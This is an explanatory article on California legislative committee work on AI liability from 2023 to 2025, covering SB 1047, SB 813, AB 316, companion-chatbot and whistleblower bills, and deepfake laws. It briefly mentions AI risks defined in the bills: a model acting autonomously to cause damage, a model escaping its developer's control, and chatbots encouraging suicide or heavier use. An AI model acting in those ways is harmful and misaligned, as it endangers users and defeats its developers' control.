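# The California Senate Judiciary Committee and AI liability bills, 2023–2025

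## The committee's powers and its AI bills of 2023 and 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee is a standing committee of the California State Senate, the upper house of the state's legislature. It examines bills that would change civil law, the rules on what people and companies owe one another and who may sue when someone breaks them. Senator Tom Umberg chaired the committee from 2023 to 2025, when California legislators began writing bills on who should be legally responsible for harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those bills went through the committee.

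In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *2023 Legislative Bill Summaries* (2023), staff counted 313 measures that came to the committee that year and sorted them under headings as varied as family law, mortgages, privacy, consumer protection and tort liability (the law of wrongful injury). Scott Wiener of San Francisco, one of the committee's eleven members in 2023, brought SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, before it in 2024.

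### How a bill moves through the committee

SB 313, a bill by Senator Bill Dodd on the state government's use of AI, followed the usual route. Dodd introduced it on February 6, 2023, according to Open States, a website that tracks state legislation. The Senate Rules Committee, which decides which policy committees will hear each bill, sent it to the Governmental Organization and Judiciary committees on February 15. The Judiciary Committee's staff analysis is dated April 14, and the committee heard the bill on April 18.

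Before a hearing, members and the public receive a committee analysis, a staff report in which a committee lawyer explains the bill and existing law, criticises the draft, and lists the bill's supporters and opponents. The committee's main AI analyses from 2023 onwards carry the initials "CK", which match those of Christian Kurpiewski, one of its counsel.

Much of the bargaining is over before the members vote. Staff propose changes, the bill's author accepts or resists them, and the analysis records the outcome. A footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says that Wiener had agreed to strike the words "in 2024" from a definition. Some concessions are larger. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, quoted a staff analysis saying that Assemblymember Buffy Wicks would limit her children's privacy bill to users whom a business actually knew to be under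 18, as the California Chamber of Commerce had wanted. Authors often confirm such deals aloud. Wiener told a committee in 2025 that he accepted its amendments "as outlined in the analysis", according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

A bill that passes the Judiciary Committee goes next to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money. Members there can place it on the "suspense file", a list of costly bills that they decide on together. SB 313 ended there, according to the California Senate's *California at the Forefront*. A bill that survives goes to a vote of the full Senate, then through the committees and floor of the other house, the Assembly, and finally to the governor, who signs or vetoes it.

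### The law that the bills start from

California already has a general rule on careless injury that applies to AI, although its text does not refer to AI. Section 1714(a) of the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for harm they cause on purpose or through a lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property or themselves. Failure to meet this duty of care is negligence, and anyone injured by it can sue for damages.

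Suppose a company sells an AI home alarm without testing it properly, and a burglar gets in because the alarm fails. The owner can sue under the general rule but must prove that the company was careless and that this caused the loss, which may be hard when nobody can say why the system failed. The section also contains an exception for harm that injured people bring on themselves, so an owner who left the back door open could recover less. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives two reasons for such a rule: it offers injured people some recourse, and the risk of a lawsuit encourages others to act carefully.

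When legislators create new duties by statute, they also have to decide who may sue over a breach. They can leave that to public officials such as the Attorney General, or they can give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue for the breach themselves. Without that right, an injured person can usually still bring a negligence claim, but has to win it under the general negligence rule.

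Federal law can also displace state law on the same matter, either because Congress says so or because the two conflict. This is called federal preemption, and it requires a federal rule with legal force. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17 (Dodd)* (2023) makes this point about a resolution endorsing the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from 2022. The Blueprint was neither binding nor official federal policy, so California could endorse it without giving up any power to legislate.

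### The AI bills of 2023

The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard three AI bills in 2023, none of which dealt with liability. Its *Agenda* (2023) for April 18 listed two of them, SB 313 and SB 721. According to the committee's staff analysis, *SB 313 (Dodd)* (2023), SB 313 would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and required state agencies to tell people when they were communicating through generative AI. SB 721, by Senator Josh Becker, would have set up a ten-member working group whose tasks included recommending a definition of AI for use in legislation, according to the committee's *SB 721 (Becker)* (2023). Neither bill had any known supporters or opponents outside the legislature. The third bill, described in the committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies and was the only one of the three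 to become law. A resolution on the Asilomar principles for responsible AI also reached the committee on August 23, and the tracking service LegiScan listed no later step.

These bills were about how the government should use or study AI. In the April analyses, staff wrote that "California does not regulate AI as such", though it had laws on particular uses such as autonomous vehicles and bots. The committee's summary for the year has sixteen entries under tort liability, on matters such as hazing, trauma kits and prescribed fire.

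AB 331, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have let people sue over algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified unequal treatment by automated tools. The Assembly Appropriations Committee killed it amid intense opposition from business groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Kills AI Bills but Social Media Restrictions Advance*. It never reached the Senate. According to the SB 1047 analysis, the bill died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, but the Assembly's own record contradicts this. Since no bill had put the question of AI liability to the Judiciary Committee in 2023, its silence that year is little evidence of its members' views.

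### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's SB 1047, which came before the committee on April 2, 2024, sought to place safety duties on private developers before anyone had suffered harm. The duties applied to "covered models", which the March 20 version defined as models trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, or that could be expected to perform similarly. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for reporting to the federal government. Wiener said that the largest models until then had probably taken about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said a model above the threshold would cost at least $100 million.

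At the centre of the bill stood the "positive safety determination". This was a finding that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modification. A hazardous capability was one that would make any of the following significantly easier:

- creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
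- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with damage of at least $500 million;
- damage of at least $500 million by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Before training a model, the developer had to establish whether it could make the determination. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down fully, write and follow a safety protocol, and hold off training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and try again to make the determination. A developer that still could not make it was allowed to put the model on the market with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk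 remained, and then had to certify compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Under the bill, a developer that made a good-faith error in a determination about its model also stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had corrected the problem. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had failed to take account of a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute or a similar body had already identified it by the time of release.

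The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Both the operators and the developers would have had to publish their prices. The state would have built a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for research.

### Who could enforce it

Only the Attorney General could sue for a breach. A court could order remedies up to deletion of the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and it could also award money to people who had suffered loss. Civil penalties ran up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Defendants were jointly and severally liable, so the state could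 collect the whole sum from any one of them. Courts could disregard a company structure if its owners had arranged it unreasonably to avoid liability and it would hinder recovery.

The bill contained no private right of action, but two of its provisions allowed for private lawsuits. One made the new duties cumulative with duties under other law and preserved existing rights and remedies, so a person injured by a covered model could still sue for negligence under section 1714(a). The other required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, which tell jurors what the law requires, for suits by people injured through a model's hazardous capability. The division was to submit them to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts. Had the state adopted such instructions, the bill's list of precautions might well have had a considerable effect on liability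 by shaping what juries took ordinary care to mean for an AI developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed both provisions without discussing them.

### Where the committee agreed with Wiener and where it did not

Staff responded most firmly to two objections from industry. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they could not train a model without the safety determination, and could not make the determination without first training the model. Staff answered that this misread the text. A developer only had to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination", and if it could not, it could still train the model under safeguards. They added that most developers would probably be unable to make the determination before training. Staff read the bill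 correctly, but their reading implies that the exemption at its centre would rarely have relieved developers of any requirements before training. By June, an Assembly committee had proposed amendments to remove the exemption and require safeguards from every developer of a covered model.

The other objection came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which wrote of "imagined threats of machines run amok" with "no basis in reality". Staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said the opposite. They cited a 2023 statement, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They added that seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values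 that make up a trained model. This reply shows that others shared Wiener's worry, but it does not establish how large the danger was or address the group's more practical complaint that developers would have to guard against misuse by third parties they did not control. Staff were more receptive to concerns about workability. They called these concerns important, noted that Wiener had committed to refining the requirements, and suggested that he clarify the defined terms and the guidance for developers.

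The committee staff's own criticisms concerned the drafting. A model could fall under the bill because of its expected score on "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models, and staff asked who would decide which benchmarks those were. They called the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and objected that the word "reasonable" appeared in too many of the definitions and standards, even though it is a common standard in tort law. In a negligence case under section 1714(a), which the committee treats as the foundation of civil liability, a jury decides what was reasonable after hearing what happened, whereas SB 1047 required companies to certify their judgment in advance, partly under penalty of perjury. Staff wanted concrete standards both for developers' sake and so that regulators and prosecutors could hold developers to them.

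Committee staff also thought that the bill left too much checking to the companies. They suggested a stronger role for the Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General, perhaps with audits by the government or accredited outsiders. In this they followed the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill but did not want companies "grading their own homework". Staff did not take up the institute's other main request, to drop the $500 million thresholds, which the institute considered far too high and very hard to assess in early testing.

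### The case for leaving it to Washington

The coalition also argued more broadly that the country needed a single set of AI rules. Biden's order already required developers of the riskiest models to report to the federal government, and federal agencies were writing testing guidelines. The coalition said a state law with its own concepts, such as "hazardous capability", would confuse developers, do little for safety, and add to a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". It asked legislators to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. In the passages that staff quoted, it did not claim that any existing federal law preempted the bill. Wiener answered that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt, and staff noted that the bill generally matched the focus of the federal order.

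After the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) also argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse, especially once it has released a model openly for others to modify. Section 1714(a) contains no such rule. Courts apply the standard of ordinary care to each defendant separately, and a malicious user's guilt does not by itself clear a careless developer of liability.

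The committee passed the bill. The full Senate later passed it 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly committee's June amendments addressed several weaknesses that Senate staff had identified. They required outside audits starting in 2028 and defined a covered model by computing power and a cost above $100 million, removing the disputed reference to benchmarks.

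### The definition of AI

The committee's most lasting contribution in 2024 was a one-sentence definition of AI. State law had none, though dozens of AI bills were before the legislature that spring, including those that became the year's laws on election deepfakes and training data. Becker's working group might have proposed a definition, but it was never formed. Committee staff therefore wrote one with Wiener and others and added it to SB 1047 by amendment. They took most of the wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union's AI Act. The word "engineered" came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Staff left out the examples of outputs that other definitions list, such as predictions and recommendations.

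Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its AB 316 analysis that a very similar sentence is now in section 11546.45.5 of the Government Code.

| Element | Committee's amendment, April 2024 | Government Code section 11546.45.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "engineered or machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Autonomy | "may operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "varies in its level of autonomy" |
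| Purpose | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What it does | "infers" from its input how to generate outputs | "can" infer from its input how to generate outputs |
| Effect | outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments | outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments |

The two versions differ little, and neither sets a minimum level of autonomy, so a simple system and a highly independent one both count as AI. The later wording was in SB 1047 by June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the bill. AB 2885, a separate 2024 bill by the committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan, then added this wording to the code, so legislators had a definition of AI to build on when they turned to liability in 2025.

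## Duty of care, immunity and the right to sue in the 2025 bills

In 2025 the committee heard several bills that dealt directly with liability. SB 813 would have shielded companies from lawsuits, AB 316 removed a possible defense, and SB 243 and SB 53 let certain people sue. Staff used the same short argument, word for word, in their analyses of SB 813 and AB 316.

### The argument for liability

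Immunity bars an injured person from recovering damages even if the defendant was careless. The argument against it is that it removes the two benefits of the general rule in section 1714(a), recourse for injured people and a reason for others to take care. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that immunity relieves people of the responsibility to act with due regard for others and makes the injured "absorb losses for which they are not responsible". They therefore called immunity provisions "disfavored".

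Staff offered no evidence on how AI companies respond to the risk of lawsuits. They quoted a law journal article's claim that there could be no AI safety without AI liability, but the quoted passage contained no support for the claim, and the article was about European law. The argument is plausible, but staff did not discuss its limits. The general rule does little to deter a company if injured people cannot prove that it was careless, and the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the harm is far larger than the company could pay for.

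### What SB 813 offered developers

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 came before the committee on April 29, 2025. Under the bill, the Attorney General would have designated one or more multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), private bodies with the power to certify AI models and applications. An applicant would submit a plan for testing systems and auditing developers, and the Attorney General would judge the applicant on its plan, staff and independence from the AI industry. Certification would be voluntary, and an MRO would grant it to developers that exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

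Companies that joined received an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff has proved the rest of the case. The defendant had to prove that an MRO had certified the system at the time of the injury. The defense covered every claim for personal injury or property damage except those for intentional misconduct, so it protected even reckless defendants. Companies that only used a certified system could also raise it.

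Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, sponsored the bill. Its open letter to legislators, *The Merits of SB 813* (2025), had 21 signers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argued that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for traditional agencies to regulate it well, but that independent experts could keep revising their standards. They added that the standards would be public and that legal protection would give developers a reason to join.

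There is a reasonable case for such a bargain. Under the negligence rule, a developer learns what a jury considers careful only after someone has been hurt. With certification, it would know in advance what was expected, and in return it would have to take more than ordinary care. If this prevented enough accidents, the public could gain more than injured people lost in damages. For that to happen, MROs would have to set higher standards than developers already meet for fear of lawsuits, and keep enforcing them. The letter mentioned only "certain legal protections under state law" and did not argue for a complete defense in particular.

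Fathom later compared its proposal to the private bodies that write accounting standards and rate green buildings, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). These examples support the idea that private experts can write good standards, but they offer less support for a legal shield, since a building's environmental rating does not stop an injured visitor from suing its owner.

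### Objections from the committee, consumer lawyers and industry

Committee staff called independent evaluation "a strong policy aim" but suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for it. They objected to what they called "near total immunity" because a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or to do more than the MRO required. A company using the system would also have a reason not to examine it at all, because knowing about a danger could help to show that the company had caused harm intentionally.

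Staff also predicted that MROs would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The Attorney General would have had few means of preventing this, because applicants would have audited their own independence, the Attorney General could not have modified their plans, and the worst penalty for an MRO would have been the loss of its designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told staff that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations that could qualify. Such a small field would have limited the competition that staff feared, but it also gave Fathom a stake in the bill.

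The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary if MROs did their job and harmful if they did not. A company that had met good standards could already tell a court so, and the court could treat those standards as the measure of due care. If the standards were poor, injured people would lose their rights without getting anything in return. This is a serious objection, because it means the defense would give a careful developer only more certainty about the outcome. A coalition of advocacy groups gave the extreme example of a certified armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to remove the MRO's designation.

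Industry groups also opposed the bill, although it would have protected their members. In the passages that staff quoted, none objected to the defense itself. CalChamber doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to approve MROs and wanted objective criteria for terms such as "heightened care". TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both complained that the bill would shut industry out of the MROs, whereas the open letter had described industry leaders as part of them.

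### The amendment and the pedestrian case

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true unless contrary evidence is produced. If an MRO had certified the system at the time of the injury, a court would presume that the developer had exercised due care. Companies that used the system would lose all protection. The amendments also told the Attorney General to set conflict-of-interest rules for MROs and minimum requirements for their plans. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

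An example from the Judiciary Committee's analysis shows how much the amendment changed. A developer gets a self-driving application certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, whose family sues both companies.

| Rule | Developer | Fleet operator |
|---|---|---|
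| Ordinary negligence | Liable if the family proves that it was careless and that this helped cause the death | Liable on the same terms; its decision to use the cars despite known problems is strong evidence of carelessness |
| SB 813 as introduced | Not liable unless its misconduct was intentional | Not liable unless its misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813 as amended | Presumed careful until the family produces evidence to the contrary, then judged as under ordinary negligence | Judged as under ordinary negligence |

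The family would probably have recovered nothing under the bill as introduced, since staff considered intent "an extremely high bar". Even the MRO might have been protected from a lawsuit, because the bill did not limit the defense to particular defendants. The amendment helped the family mainly by restoring its claim against the fleet operator. The developer does nothing careless in staff's example, so it might have won under any of the three rules.

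### What the presumption was worth

The presumption added very little protection for developers, because California law already required the injured person to prove carelessness. Section 521 of the Evidence Code, reproduced in Justia's *CA Ev Code § 521* (2025), puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that another person failed to take the required care.

The California Evidence Code recognizes two kinds of rebuttable presumption (Justia, *2009 California Evidence Code*, 2009). The first affects the burden of producing evidence. A jury must assume the presumed fact until the other side introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding, and then decides the question "without regard to the presumption" (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 604*). The second affects the burden of proof, so the other side must disprove the presumed fact. It covers presumptions that serve a wider public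 policy (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 605*).

McNerney's amendment did not specify which kind of presumption it created. It allowed contrary evidence to overcome the presumption, which suggests the first kind, but its purpose of encouraging certification suggests the second. The choice would hardly have mattered to the pedestrian's family, because section 521 already required them to prove that the developer was careless. The first kind would have required them to offer evidence of carelessness, and the second would have required them to prove it.

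The developer also could not have asked the jury to count the presumption as proof of care, because the Evidence Code does not treat presumptions as evidence. The California Courts of Appeal (1968) applied that rule to an older presumption of due care. The certificate itself could still be evidence, but the developer could have used it without SB 813.

A presumption has more effect when it helps the party with the burden of proof. Section 669, quoted in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Evidence Code* (2026), presumes a lack of due care when a person's violation of a law causes the kind of injury the law was designed to prevent. The defendant then has to justify its conduct. SB 813's presumption might have mattered if a plaintiff relied on section 669, but the amendment did not explain how courts should reconcile the two presumptions.

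The amendment met the committee's main objection by removing most of the benefit developers would have gained from certification. Appropriations staff still described the amended bill as "a shield against liability". They also thought the presumption might encourage more people to sue, which is hard to follow because the presumption favored defendants. Fathom soon looked for another incentive. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said a 2026 version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026, the Senate's summary of the rewritten bill listed no presumption, and TechNet was complaining that the plan "lacks clear incentives".

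In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), on a bill to register AI auditors, staff praised independent audits for creating a record of whether a company had exercised reasonable care. Such a record can help either side in court, and the court still decides liability. Staff thought mandatory audits would prevent a race to the bottom, although companies would still pay their own auditors. They did not explain why this would be less of a problem for auditors than for MROs, but AB 1405 had stricter conflict-of-interest rules. For example, it barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it.

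### AB 316 and the claim that the AI did it

AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, barred defendants who had developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. Staff wrote that this preserved the principle that people answer for the harm they cause, however sophisticated their tools.

Their one example of the defense came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and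 fees. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that there were "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses", so the bill was a precaution. One of its sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, argued that people should not have to wait decades while companies tried out new theories in court. That is a fair reason to settle the question early, especially as the Canadian tribunal's decision in the Air Canada case does not bind California's courts. But the decision also suggests that judges would have rejected the defense without a new law. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, called it "a small step" and noted that it did not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

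TechNet and CalChamber accepted the bill's aim but argued that a court might read its wording as a ban on any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on what caused the harm, whether the defendant could have foreseen it, and how far others were at fault. Staff replied that the bill only stopped defendants from asserting that AI had caused the harm on its own. Plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims, and defendants could still present relevant evidence.

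In the pedestrian case, this would mean that the fleet operator could not blame the software's independence, but it could show that the pedestrian had run into the road or that another company's faulty brakes had caused the crash. Staff's reading is the natural one, but the provision they summarized contained no express exception for such evidence, so the industry groups had reason to ask for clearer wording. Foreseeability is the hardest defense to separate from the one the bill prohibited. A developer that had tested its system thoroughly might say that nobody could have predicted what it did, which is a legitimate answer to a negligence claim but sounds much like blaming the system's independence.

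### Who could sue under SB 243 and SB 53

On April 8, 2025, the committee heard two bills that created new duties for AI companies and gave different people the right to enforce them. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 covered companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators would have to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human, take reasonable steps to stop it from encouraging heavier use, and have a protocol for users who expressed suicidal thoughts.

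SB 243 included a private right of action, under which anyone who suffered "injury in fact" because of a violation could sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff described this remedy in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) without arguing for or against it. Their suggestions concerned the independence of auditors and the use of operators' annual reports, and they gave far more space to free-speech objections.

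The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary examined the right to sue more closely in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). Staff explained that a user needed a concrete injury, such as a worsened mental health condition, and that a missing notice alone would not be enough. They expected actual damages in such cases to exceed the $1,000 minimum almost every time. This expectation may be wrong if courts count each missed reminder as a separate violation, since a user with a modest injury and 30 missed reminders could then recover $30,000.

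The right to sue would also spare users from having to persuade a jury, as they would in an ordinary negligence claim, that a careful operator would have had a suicide protocol, because the statute already required one. They would still have to show that the violation had caused the injury. In the SB 813 analysis three weeks later, staff used this remedy as an argument against immunity. They wrote that if an MRO certified a chatbot and it then encouraged users to kill themselves, SB 813 would hinder a family's claim despite the right to sue in SB 243.

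Wiener's SB 53 addressed part of the subject of his vetoed SB 1047, which only the Attorney General could have enforced. The version before the committee protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. These companies could not punish employees for reporting a "critical risk" to the authorities or to colleagues with power to investigate. The bill defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack or by escaping its developer's control.

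Staff wrote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill authorized "civil actions" over violations but did not specify who could bring them. The bill's text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), suggests that employees could. It allowed an employee to seek a court order against the company and a successful plaintiff to recover legal fees, but it did not expressly list who could sue. It defined employees broadly, including corporate officers and unpaid advisors who worked on risk. It gave no new claim to people harmed by a model and set no civil penalties for the Attorney General to collect. Penalties were added later, and under the enacted law only the Attorney General can seek them, while employees can sue over retaliation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees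 in the AI Sector* (2025).

SB 53 helped employees in court far more than the amended SB 813 would have helped developers. An employee only had to show that reporting a risk had probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company then had to prove, by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Staff justified protecting whistleblowers at length, arguing that insiders often know of dangers that regulators lack the expertise to detect. They described the shift in the burden of proof without defending it, and the committee received no timely opposition to the bill.

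None of these analyses gives a rule for when a new duty should come with a private right of action. One possible rule is that the person whom the duty directly protects can sue, which would fit both SB 243, where that person is the chatbot user, and SB 53, where it is the whistleblower. Staff did not state this rule, and it would not explain SB 1047, whose safety duties protected the public but gave injured people no new right to sue. The committee's argument that liability compensates victims and encourages care would favor private suits under almost any safety law. Staff used that argument against a bill that would have removed existing claims and for a bill that protected them, but did not apply it when they analyzed SB 243 and SB 53, where legislators had to decide whether to create new rights to sue.

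## Free speech and federal preemption

A user can sue under SB 243 only if the duties in the bill are lawful. Opponents of California's AI bills usually argue either that they violate the First Amendment, which stops federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech, or that federal law preempts them.

### The free-speech test and SB 243

California Senate Judiciary Committee staff set out the First Amendment test in their analysis of SB 243. Under that test, a law is content-neutral if its purpose is unrelated to what people say, as with a limit on loudspeaker volume. Such a law faces intermediate scrutiny, so the state must tailor it narrowly to a significant government interest but need not choose the least restrictive method. A law is content-based if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone has broken it. Courts presume that a content-based law is unconstitutional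 and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling purpose.

The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, so laws that require notices raise similar questions. Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech. Staff wrote that such a law generally stands if it directly advances a substantial government interest.

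Staff did not apply this test to SB 243 or predict how a court would rule. They quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that expected the bill to fail, and then the bill's supporters.

The duty to discourage heavier use also covered rewards at unpredictable intervals. EFF called the whole duty a blanket restriction on speech that would face strict scrutiny, and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, including adults, could experience. The two parts of the duty may deserve different treatment. The restriction on rewards could reasonably be called content-neutral, because an official can check their timing without reading the conversation. To decide whether a chatbot encouraged someone to keep talking, however, an official would have to examine what it said.

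Supporters focused on the harm. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that other digital products had long used variable rewards to increase engagement, often at the expense of mental health. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that companies designed companion chatbots to be addictive. Staff added press reports about two teenagers, one of whom killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot. This is good evidence of a compelling interest in protecting minors, but it does little to address EFF's point about adults.

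A later ruling on social media helps the state somewhat. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which took California's side, reported an August 2026 order against Google, Meta and TikTok over SB 976, a state law on addictive feeds. EPIC called the order a major blow to the companies' argument that addictive features are protected speech. The order concerned feeds for minors, so it more strongly supports the rule on the timing of rewards than a rule on what a chatbot may say to an adult.

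The suicide protocol is harder to defend as content-neutral, because a user's words about suicide or self-harm trigger it. EFF accepted that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing suicide. It objected that operators could not tell what would count as an adequate protocol, because the bill listed a referral to crisis services but qualified it with "including, but not limited to". Legislators could have met much of this objection by listing every required step.

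The duty to remind users that a chatbot is not human is the safest of the three. The reminder is a short factual statement by a business to its customer. EFF did not object to it in the passages that staff quoted. EFF objected instead to a notice warning that chatbots might not suit some minors, because the notice assumed that every companion chatbot was risky. TechNet and CalChamber called the reminders unnecessary for general-purpose models, which is an argument about cost more than about free speech. An operator could still argue that a reminder in the middle of a role-playing story interrupts creative expression, to which the lenient test for commercial speech might not apply.

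Operators also had to report each year how often they had detected suicidal thoughts among users. According to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025), Assembly staff saw a risk in this requirement and pointed to *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked key parts of AB 587, a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law compelled non-commercial speech. Senate staff had listed AB 587 only as a law in litigation. California could argue that a count of incidents reveals less of a company's opinions than an account of its moderation policies does. Padilla told the Assembly committee in July that he was willing to keep working on the First Amendment concerns.

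### AB 2655 and Section 230

Committee staff had been more willing to make predictions a year earlier. On July 2, 2024, the committee heard two bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with digital tools. Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million users in California. Near an election, platforms had to block fake portrayals likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result, and they had to label some other fakes.

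The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024) warned that the bill might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state law. Committee staff expected a legal challenge and wrote that the bill would "arguably be vulnerable" to it on free-speech grounds.

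Berman agreed to several amendments to reduce these risks:

- Plaintiffs could no longer recover legal fees, which left court orders as the only remedy.
- A platform would be liable only if it knew that content fell under the bill or recklessly disregarded the truth. The earlier draft had also covered platforms that merely should have known.
- Platforms no longer had to carry candidates' labelled deepfakes of themselves.

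Supporters justified the first change by arguing that Section 230 was less of a problem if nobody could win damages. Staff acknowledged that some courts, including the California Supreme Court, had applied Section 230 even to court orders, but considered the question unsettled nationally. The committee passed the bill 9 to 2, and Umberg presented it on the Senate floor, where it passed 31 to 9, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024).

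The theory failed in August 2025, when Judge John Mendez said that no part of AB 2655 could be "salvaged" from Section 230, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing any of the law against X Corp. and Rumble, two platforms that had sued. Mendez did not rule on their free-speech claims, so the committee's other warning about the law remained untested.

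California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. That promise ends if the state appeals and a higher court throws out the judgment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025).

Section 230 is probably a smaller threat to SB 243, because it protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides, and a companion chatbot's replies come from the operator's own system.

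### AB 2839 and the limits of the malice rule

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's AB 2839 targeted people who distributed deceptive election material. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), staff were more confident about this bill, calling it "arguably narrowly tailored" though they thought it might face a challenge. The bill applied only near elections, required clear and convincing evidence, and covered only people who acted with malice, meaning they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

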